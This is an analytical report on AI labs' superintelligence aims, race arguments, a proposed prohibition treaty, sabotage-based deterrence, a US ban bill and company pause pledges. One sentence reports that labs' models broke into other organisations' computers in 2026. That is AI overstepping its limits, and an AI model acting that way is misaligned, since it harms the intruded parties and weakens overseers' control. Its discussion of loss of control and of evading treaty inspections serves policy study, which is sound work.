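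He hoped that such a system would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, was about the dangers, including AI that people can't control, biological weapons and dictatorship. He also dismissed stopping AI development, or even substantially slowing it, as untenable. Yet by June, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily stop frontier development, according to a statement quoted in The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki map OpenAI’s “third phase”*. The two positions are compatible if that option doesn't exist yet and someone has to create it.

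Google DeepMind has mostly described its goal as AGI. Shane Legg, one of its founders, helped to popularise the term in the 2000s. In a 2023 paper, he and colleagues divided progress into levels, from AI that equals an unskilled person to AI that outperforms everyone, and put superintelligence at the top. DeepMind therefore treats superintelligence as a later stage of the same project and has had no separate division for it. In an April 2025 safety paper, the company focused on AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks, and considered such AI plausible by 2030. Hassabis talks mainly about what AGI could do for science, such as curing diseases and finding new sources of energy.

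Musk speaks freely of "digital superintelligence". xAI's official purpose is to understand the universe, and he argues that a truth-seeking AI would find humanity interesting enough to keep. He has repeatedly put the chance that AI goes disastrously wrong at 10% to 20%. When he introduced xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could but didn't think a pause was realistic. In June 2025, he told young founders that he had held back from AI for years, until he accepted that it would happen with or without him and decided he would rather take part than watch.

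### Chinese developers

Alibaba has come closest to describing the goal as American labs do. At its annual cloud conference in September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was certain but only a beginning, and that the final goal was artificial superintelligence. In his three-stage roadmap, AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Wu tied the roadmap to Alibaba's main interest in AI, selling computing power, and predicted that only five or six giant cloud platforms would survive worldwide.

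DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai usually describe their goal as AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, argued in a 2024 interview that China had relied on other countries' inventions for long enough and should contribute its own. American executives often justify their work by warning that a rival could get there first, while Liang appeals more to prestige and scientific ambition. These companies have published less than the American labs about losing control of AI, though their staff do express worries. In November 2025, Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, said at a conference that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, mainly because it could take over most work within 10 to 20 years.

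### The descriptions compared

The table summarises what the companies or their leaders had said by mid-2026. "None" in the fifth column means the company had no separate unit with superintelligence in its name or remit.

| Company | Term | Stated benefit | Stated danger | Dedicated unit | Stated reason to build it rather than abstain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Superintelligence; AGI | Faster science, prosperity, more power for individuals | Loss of control, new pathogens, concentrated power | None since 2024, but describes the whole company as one | Stopping is risky and difficult; wide access keeps power spread out |
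| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | Advances in medicine and materials | AI without limits or human control | MAI Superintelligence Team | To keep the most advanced AI in people's service |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence | Help with each person's own goals | A few companies or governments in control | Meta Superintelligence Labs | Other labs build for institutions, not individuals |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | Decades of medical progress in a few years | Loss of control, weapons, dictatorship | None | It is coming regardless, so careful developers should be at the frontier |
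| Google DeepMind | AGI | Scientific discovery, cures, energy | Misuse and misalignment | None | To solve scientific problems that people can't solve alone |
| xAI | Digital superintelligence | Understanding the universe | Human extinction | None | It is happening anyway, so better to take part |
| Alibaba | Artificial superintelligence | Solutions to problems beyond human ability | Little emphasis | None | To supply the computing platform of the future |
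| DeepSeek | AGI | Basic research that others can build on | Mass unemployment, according to one researcher | None | China should invent and not only follow |

### "It is coming anyway"

Altman used this argument before OpenAI existed. In May 2015, he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Amodei argues that if one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and that if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

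Even if superintelligence is inevitable, the date it arrives can still change. A pause only has to delay it long enough to make it safer, so someone can be certain it will come and still want it to come five years later. Inevitability is a better argument against one company stopping alone, because that might delay the technology by only a few weeks or months.

But the same reasoning reduces the good that one company can claim to do. If rivals would build superintelligence almost as soon without OpenAI, they would also cure the diseases almost as soon. So a lab can't easily claim both that its work will save millions of lives by speeding up progress and that its withdrawal wouldn't affect the danger. It can still claim that it would build a safer or fairer system than its rivals.

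When chief executives say that nobody can stop the technology, they can also help make that true. In the assurance game described earlier, a company stops only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to stop too, and these statements make every other developer less likely to expect restraint. OpenAI's $1.4 trillion commitment has a similar effect, because a rival can reasonably doubt that a company with such obligations would stop.

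### "Better us than others"

Anthropic has made this argument most openly. It describes its existence as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the frontier. It also argues that a successful, careful company can push others to adopt better practices, which it calls a race to the top. Altman warned in *Three Observations* that the likely alternative to empowering individuals was authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance. Meta and Microsoft make similar but milder claims.

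Whether a careful new lab lowers the overall risk of disaster depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs are equally likely to win and each would run a 20% risk of disaster if it did. A third lab then joins that would run only a 10% risk, and all three have an equal chance of winning. If the others don't change their behaviour, the overall risk falls to about 17%. If they copy the newcomer's precautions and cut their own risk to 15%, it falls to about 13%. But if the extra competition makes them hurry and raises their risk to 25%, the overall risk stays at 20%. Anthropic's bet therefore requires that it improves its rivals' safety or at least doesn't hurry them much.

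The record gives some reason to doubt this. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly because they distrusted Google. Some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic because they wanted a more careful company, and Musk and Sutskever each later started his own company for related reasons. Each time, people worried about the race added another competitor to it. But Anthropic also published the first company safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within months. There is evidence for both effects, and nobody has measured which is larger.

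Companies can also use competition to discourage newcomers. In October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to move before the start-up Stability did. He thought this would help discourage similarly powerful releases and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. The email, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, is another document from Musk's lawsuit. Having fewer competitors might have made the race safer, but it would also have been good for OpenAI's business.

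The "better us" argument justifies a careful lab in refusing to pause alone, since a less careful one might take its place, but not in refusing a pause that binds all labs. A lab that believes its rivals are reckless should especially want such an agreement, if it can check whether they comply.

### "Everyone will benefit"

The promise of wide benefits makes delay look harmful. If superintelligence would cure a disease, more people die with each month of delay, and Altman's comparison of AI with rural electrification suggests that holding it back would be unfair to the people who have least. But how widely the benefits spread doesn't affect whether the system is safe, and a disaster would also affect everyone, including people who had never used the technology.

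A pause in frontier training also wouldn't stop companies from improving access to existing models and making them cheaper to run. If costs kept falling tenfold a year, the rate Altman estimated, using a given model would cost about a third as much after a six-month pause. The real saving would probably be smaller, because part of that fall comes from new models that do the same work more efficiently. People would still have to wait for any benefit that needs a more capable system, such as a cure that current models can't find.

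Wide access can even be a reason for caution. Altman warned in *Our principles* that extremely capable models might make it easier to create a new pathogen, and concluded that society would need defences no AI lab could provide alone. Those defences take time to build, and the more people can use such a model, the more important it is to have them in place first.

### Sales pitch or sincere belief

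Critics of OpenAI accuse it of talking about superintelligence to attract money and avoid regulation. *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) places the April proposals in a period of growing competition and preparation for a stock market listing. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reports that others called the proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". The Decoder noted that Altman's principles also justified his business decisions. For example, he used universal prosperity to explain why OpenAI was buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue was relatively small.

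Talk of superintelligence also helps with hiring. Researchers who can choose between several rich employers may prefer one that promises the most important invention in history. Zuckerberg announced Meta's goal and its new recruits in the same memo. It's hard to separate the effect of the promise from that of pay, since Meta offered both.

There is also evidence of sincerity. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI company to promote then. His private email to Musk that May used the same reasoning as his later public statements, although Musk was a possible funder and soon became one. Altman's attempt to calm the rumours in January 2025 is harder to explain if he wanted only hype. In September 2026, OpenAI published an essay whose author wrote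 that internal results led him to strongly expect progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, and who called for "extreme caution".

Warnings of catastrophe don't show whether lab leaders believe they can build superintelligence, because such warnings can also make a product sound powerful. Spending is better evidence, but much of the money belongs to investors, and a chief executive could spend it on the chance of superintelligence without being confident of success. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Altman as saying that he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence for the first time in more than a decade. He may have said this because he believed superintelligence was coming or because he wanted to promote OpenAI.

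Most likely, the leaders broadly believe what they say and describe the goal in the way that suits their companies. A leader who believes that superintelligence could be catastrophic has a reason to accept a joint pause, but if he also believes that only his own company can be trusted with it, he has a strong reason to build it first. A leader who doesn't believe in superintelligence would see little danger in continuing and would lose customers by stopping. Whether or not its leader is sincere, a company's description of its goal is a poor guide to whether it would stop, unless it also accepts conditions that someone else can enforce.

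## Calls to prohibit superintelligence and the argument from rivalry with China

On 22 October 2025, six days before OpenAI presented its timetable for an automated researcher, the Future of Life Institute launched a campaign to prohibit superintelligence. The following month, four researchers published a draft treaty to enforce such a ban. The most common objection to both is that China would carry on and win. Supporters of a ban have several replies. Another group of authors would prefer that rival states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. By the end of 2026, a bill to ban superintelligence was also before the US Congress.

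### The Statement on Superintelligence

The statement is a single sentence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the institute, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

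The first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but many others worked outside AI, such as Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former head of the US armed forces. Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and the Pope's adviser on AI also signed. The AI Track's *Leading AI, Business, and Media Figures Call for Superintelligence Ban* also lists several researchers based in China and gives a total of more than 850 signatories on launch day. After signing opened to the public, the Future of Life Institute counted over 15,000 names by that evening.

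The heads of the leading labs did not sign. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* lists Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Mustafa Suleyman and Elon Musk among the non-signatories, along with David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI. The organisers still quoted earlier remarks by all five. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, according to Futurism's *Steves Unite*, but by 2025 he had his own frontier lab.

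The pause in the 2023 letter would have ended after six months. The prohibition has no end date, so developers would have to meet the conditions before it was lifted. But the statement is less demanding in another way, because it doesn't identify any current work that has to stop, while the letter would have stopped the largest training runs immediately.

The statement's signatories disagree about how to describe it. One stressed in Asia Times that it was a call for a global ban, not a temporary pause. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Which description fits better depends on whether anyone can meet the conditions for lifting the prohibition. The signatories didn't say how to measure a scientific consensus, or whether public support in one country would be enough. If a few prominent pessimists could prevent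 a consensus, the prohibition might be permanent in practice.

Alongside the statement, the Future of Life Institute published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to Hardin, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current, unregulated development of AI.

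A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the majority. The wording of the questions might have increased it, since a group that wants a ban commissioned them and most people had probably thought little about superintelligence before. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but the poll doesn't support that claim, because people who reject unregulated development might accept a race under regulation.

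In the full results from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a majority of respondents also believed that somebody would develop superhuman AI anyway. So the poll is decent evidence that Americans would support a ban, and that many of them, like the industry, doubt it would work.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a treaty prohibiting superintelligence would involve. The researchers are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, and they think superintelligence built with anything like current methods could well kill everyone. Their treaty would have no fixed end date and could last for decades. They call its numbers best guesses and admit that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

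They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the treaty limits the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. The last column of the table shows how long 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take to do that computation, on Scher and colleagues' assumptions about how efficiently people use them.

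| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| A new model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ FLOP | Prohibition | Over 73 days |
| Any run over 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition | Over 2 years |

These limits are low. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, or 20 times the maximum. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have let every lab catch up with GPT-4, while under the treaty nobody could train a model on that scale again. People could keep using existing models, and a technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

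Before a training run in the middle band, the developer would hand over its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only training methods from an approved list.

The treaty depends on knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a facility open to inspection. The country would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Private owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

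Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips partly because a cluster that small would need two years to reach the main training limit. But it would need only 73 days to reach the limit on further training of an existing model, so somebody with an unregistered but legal cluster and a downloaded open-weight model could break that rule without inspectors watching. The treaty would let its technical body lower the chip limit, and they mention eight chips as a possibility.

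Inspectors at the registered sites would have to distinguish training from ordinary use. They could install cameras, measure power consumption, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also restrict the connections between chips, because training requires far more communication between them than answering users' questions does. Hardware that reports how a chip is being used would make this easier, but Scher and colleagues think it is two to five years away.

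The treaty also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues concede is normally a bad idea. Better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, well under the main limit. The treaty therefore restricts research into more efficient general-purpose training, training spread across many small sites, better AI chips and better ways of making them. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. This may be feasible because the number of people involved is small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of them critical.

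A country that suspected a hidden project could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council approved, the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Approval would have to be unanimous, and the council's only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this with permanent inspectors at declared sites, spying by both countries, and asylum for whistleblowers.

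States that refused to join would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members would start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

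This would put strong pressure on a small country. It's much less convincing against China or the United States, because bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war. For those two, the treaty would work only as long as each preferred it to a race.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed has also become harder to enforce since they wrote it. In August 2025, they judged that existing models weren't obviously good enough at AI research to advance it much, so inspectors could largely ignore how people used those models. They warned that later models would require more invasive controls. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was calling its system a research intern, so a treaty that allowed unrestricted use of the models existing by then might no longer stop progress.

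### Why a halt might help China

Scher and colleagues accept part of the objection about China. They think a unilateral American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They also think their treaty would give up the American lead. A joint American and Chinese halt that didn't bind other countries would last longer, but they expect someone else would catch up within a couple of years.

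People who want America to keep developing superintelligence can make a strong argument from rivalry with China. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, whoever builds it first may be able to dictate terms to everyone else, perhaps permanently. An American halt could then leave an authoritarian government in control of the most powerful technology ever built, and give America no second chance to compete. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

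A treaty might not solve the problem, because cheating would be easier for China than for the United States. An American company that broke the rules would face journalists, courts and employees who can resign and talk. A secret Chinese programme inside a military facility would face much less scrutiny, even if whistleblowers were offered asylum. A long halt would also give China time to improve its chip industry, which is one of its main weaknesses. The treaty restricts chip research, but inspectors would have to enforce that rule too.

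The timing of a pause also matters. Suppose America is seven months ahead and can use up that lead only once. Safety researchers would probably learn more by spending those months studying nearly superintelligent models than studying today's. On this view, stopping now wastes the lead, and a careful country should instead try to lengthen it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Amodei called in July 2026 for tighter controls on the chips and distillation techniques that help China develop powerful open-weight models.

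In November, Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The argument from rivalry with China is much stronger against America stopping alone than against both countries stopping. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a race ends in disaster 30% of the time, and America wins 80% of the races that don't. If America stops alone, China continues with less reason to hurry, so the risk of disaster falls to 20%, but China wins whenever disaster is avoided. On a scale where a disaster is 0 and an American success is 1, stopping alone is better for America only if it values a Chinese success at more than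 about 0.85.

Now suppose both countries stop until the risk has fallen to 5%, and then have an equal chance of succeeding. Stopping is better for America than racing if it values a Chinese success at more than about 0.25. Many Americans who would hate to lose to China could accept that deal if they trusted China to keep it.

### Replies to the argument

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman reply that the assumptions behind the race also make it extremely dangerous for whoever is ahead. If superintelligence would bring decisive military power, China has a strong reason to prevent America from getting it, by force if necessary. A hurried American project would also be more likely to lose control of its AI. And if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it could have enough power to threaten democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman therefore see the situation as a trust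 dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

Someone who expects a smaller advantage from superintelligence can avoid the trap, because China would have less reason to start a war over it. But then America would also have less reason to race. That reply is weakest if the advantage is large enough to pursue but too small to fight over. States have competed for many military technologies of that kind without attacking each other.

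Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes nuclear conflict more likely and leaves too little time for safety research to be effective. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser, because a country with nuclear weapons on submarines, for instance, might be able to retaliate against a far more intelligent opponent. They conclude that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits of winning with much less risk.

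Their case depends on China being willing to cooperate. If China refused any deal, America would have to choose between racing and falling behind, and judging by the invented numbers above, many Americans would probably choose to race.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group where Lifland works, has a plan that allows for China refusing a deal. It wants America to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious. America would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The deal could follow the group's own "Plan A" or "Plan S", which is Scher and colleagues' treaty. America would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race no matter what. It would then develop AI as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

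Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei seems to think a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland expects it to take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, and America's lead over China is much shorter than that. If he is right, a policy that relies on staying ahead of China can't provide enough time, however wisely America uses its lead.

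His plan answers the objection better than a simple halt, because China couldn't count on American labs staying stopped. If China's leaders fear a race, they would have a reason to sign before those labs resumed. But America would have to decide how long to wait. Scher and colleagues mention that the START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent negotiation, while America's lead in AI is about seven months. Two governments could perhaps agree on a temporary freeze in seven months, but probably not on a full treaty with inspections. A Chinese government that wanted to catch up could also prolong the talks while its labs kept working.

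### Deterrence through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way to restrain the race without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this arrangement, no state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence first, because each knows its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

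The sabotage could start with spying and covert interference in a training run. If that failed, a rival could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them, and finally to missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such attacks are much easier to carry out than to defend against, and that the world's AI powers are already in this position. They want governments to make it more stable by being clear about how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities. The rest of their strategy is to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and to strengthen each country's economy and military with AI.

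Wang took charge of Meta's attempt to build superintelligence, Meta Superintelligence Labs, less than four months after he and his co-authors published the paper, in which they argued that a rush for superintelligence gives other countries a reason to attack. His new job doesn't directly contradict their position, since they support competition in AI and object to bids for dominance. But a Chinese official would have trouble telling whether Meta's Prometheus data centre was ordinary competition or a bid for dominance, whatever Wang intends.

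When Wang warned about losing control in November 2026, he also said the industry should stop assuming superintelligence is inevitable. According to the news site Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, replied that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that the government should intervene. Fithian proposed that labs immediately stop training new frontier models and that negotiations with China follow, much the same sequence as Lifland's.

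Deterrence works only if sabotage is likely enough to succeed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state would gain 10 from dominance and lose 1 if its project were sabotaged. Trying for dominance is then worthwhile unless a rival has at least a 91% chance of detecting and stopping the project in time. The threat of sabotage deters more when carrying it out is more dangerous. If sabotage is likely to lead to a war in which the state would lose 10, a 50% chance of success is enough to deter it.

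Achieving a 91% chance would be hard. Spies can detect a new data centre more easily than a new training method, and an AI system doing research may look much like one serving ordinary customers. If self-improvement took only a few weeks, a rival might notice too late. A state could also move its chips underground or spread them across many sites to protect them from this kind of attack.

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but states have not agreed on when ordinary AI development becomes a bid for dominance. A state might attack a harmless project by mistake, or wait too long because each new model was only slightly better than the last. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues also relies on the threat of sabotage, but it sets a threshold for states to enforce, at 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty may therefore be more useful for clarifying when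 deterrence applies than for replacing it.

### What China says it is aiming for

All these arguments depend on whether China is trying to build superintelligence. Its government has not publicly announced a programme to do so. Its main AI policy, "AI Plus", promotes the use of AI in industry, science, healthcare and government. In August 2025, the State Council set targets of more than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The five-year plan that China's legislature approved in March 2026 continues the policy.

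Chinese officials also say that AI must remain safe and controllable. A national safety framework from September 2025 lists loss of human control among the risks, and Beijing has proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. In September 2026 it agreed to hold regular talks with Washington. The American name for the talks mentions superintelligence, while the Chinese name mentions only AI.

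Chinese companies' stated goals of AGI or superintelligence are more ambitious than their government's plans, but not all of these companies expect to win. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less.

On this evidence, China has strong labs that want to reach the frontier and a government that mostly talks about using AI. That makes a race to superintelligence look less certain than many American politicians assume, and it gives negotiators some basis for talks. But public statements can't rule out a secret programme, and the government could change its priorities quickly if it decided that superintelligence was close. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and supports a temporary global pause, told critics that it is too early to give up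 on international policy and that China is worried about existential risk too, but nobody can find out how worried it is without making it an offer.

### Calls for a ban in the US Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence in the United States. Developers would also have to pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which would force them to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent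 AI*.

The sponsors have described superintelligence in two ways. In their summary, it includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. In the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, it must exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also include AI that could disempower humanity. The first is much broader, because it covers AGI and arguably some models already on sale. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so companies would need to know which version applied.

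The bill is stricter than the 2025 statement because its ban on superintelligence is permanent, with no conditions for lifting it. The bill would make it official US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, but American labs would have to stop even if those efforts failed and China continued. In effect, Sanders and Casar have adopted the first two steps of Lifland's plan without the third. The objection about China therefore applies more strongly to their bill than to the draft treaty.

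Some people at the labs support a ban anyway. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said that the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

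In September, the bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree even on much milder rules. That month, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up existing bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

After November's elections, Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who also wants both, said they couldn't wait until 2027. The legislation will almost certainly have to wait, because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Even if Congress passed it, President Trump could veto it, and he has resisted much weaker forms of oversight.

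## Company promises to pause and the pauses made, 2018 to September 2026

In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful rival that was about to reach AGI. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, and OpenAI left its own out of a new statement of principles that April. Both companies still paused some work that summer, after their models broke into other organisations' computers.

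### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI published a charter in 2018, when it was still a small research laboratory. OpenAI wrote that it was worried the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

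This promise went further than a pause, because OpenAI would have put its own staff to work for the winner. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, this was an enmity of zero, meaning that a team does not mind if another team wins. If every lab had made the same promise and trusted the others to keep it, there would have been little reason to race.

But the promise covered only rivals that OpenAI itself judged to be careful. OpenAI would also have had to estimate a rival's chance of success without seeing its best research, which labs keep secret. In early 2023, OpenAI still cited the clause as one way its structure gave it the right incentives. It also cited a cap on shareholders' returns, which it gave up when it restructured in October 2025.

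Altman's five principles of April 2026 don't include the promise (Euronews, 2026). He had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. The charter assumed that one project would finish first and that the safest course was to help it. Someone who thinks no single project should win has less reason to promise that help.

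OpenAI never announced that it was invoking the clause. By April 2026, it expected to have an automated AI researcher within two years, and Anthropic's models were about as capable as OpenAI's. Anthropic therefore arguably came close to meeting the condition around the time the promise disappeared.

### Anthropic's conditional pause of 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out a series of AI Safety Levels, each listing the protections that models of a certain capability would need. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, says Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the levels "implicitly" required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

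For example, the third level applied to models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Before using such a model, Anthropic needed filters that blocked dangerous questions and answers, and better protection against theft of the weights. If the model was ready before the filters, Anthropic had to delay using it.

Anthropic put the third level into effect in May 2025 and never announced a training pause because of it. Anthropic (2026), explaining the 2026 changes, says that the costs were reasonable and that the policy pushed it to develop better filters. This is decent evidence that a conditional promise to pause can speed up safety work without an actual pause, at least when one company can develop the safeguards by itself.

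The pledge was less firm at higher levels because Anthropic left the fourth and later ones largely undefined. It had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, but withdrew that promise in March 2025. On 14 May 2025, shortly before putting the third level into effect, it narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer required protecting model weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of outside users, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little risk.

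Anthropic also widened the exceptions that rivals' actions could trigger. In 2023, it allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. It would also have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

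### What other labs would do about a careless rival

OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework addresses harms of at least thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

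If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own in that area. It first has to confirm rigorously that this has happened, and three conditions apply:

- OpenAI judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back up that claim.

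The third condition stops two labs from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because a lab with this rule can never let its safeguards fall below its rival's. But if a third lab has no such rule, both can still lower their safeguards almost to its level. If OpenAI's safeguards were at 80 on some scale and a careless rival released a model with safeguards at 30, the third condition alone would let OpenAI lower its own to 31.

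The first condition is easier to meet for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist needs only one unprotected model, so a second one of similar ability may add little danger. A model that might escape control adds its own risk however many others exist. If two such models each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the combined risk would be almost 10%. OpenAI could therefore have good reason to use the exception for weapons advice but not for a misaligned model.

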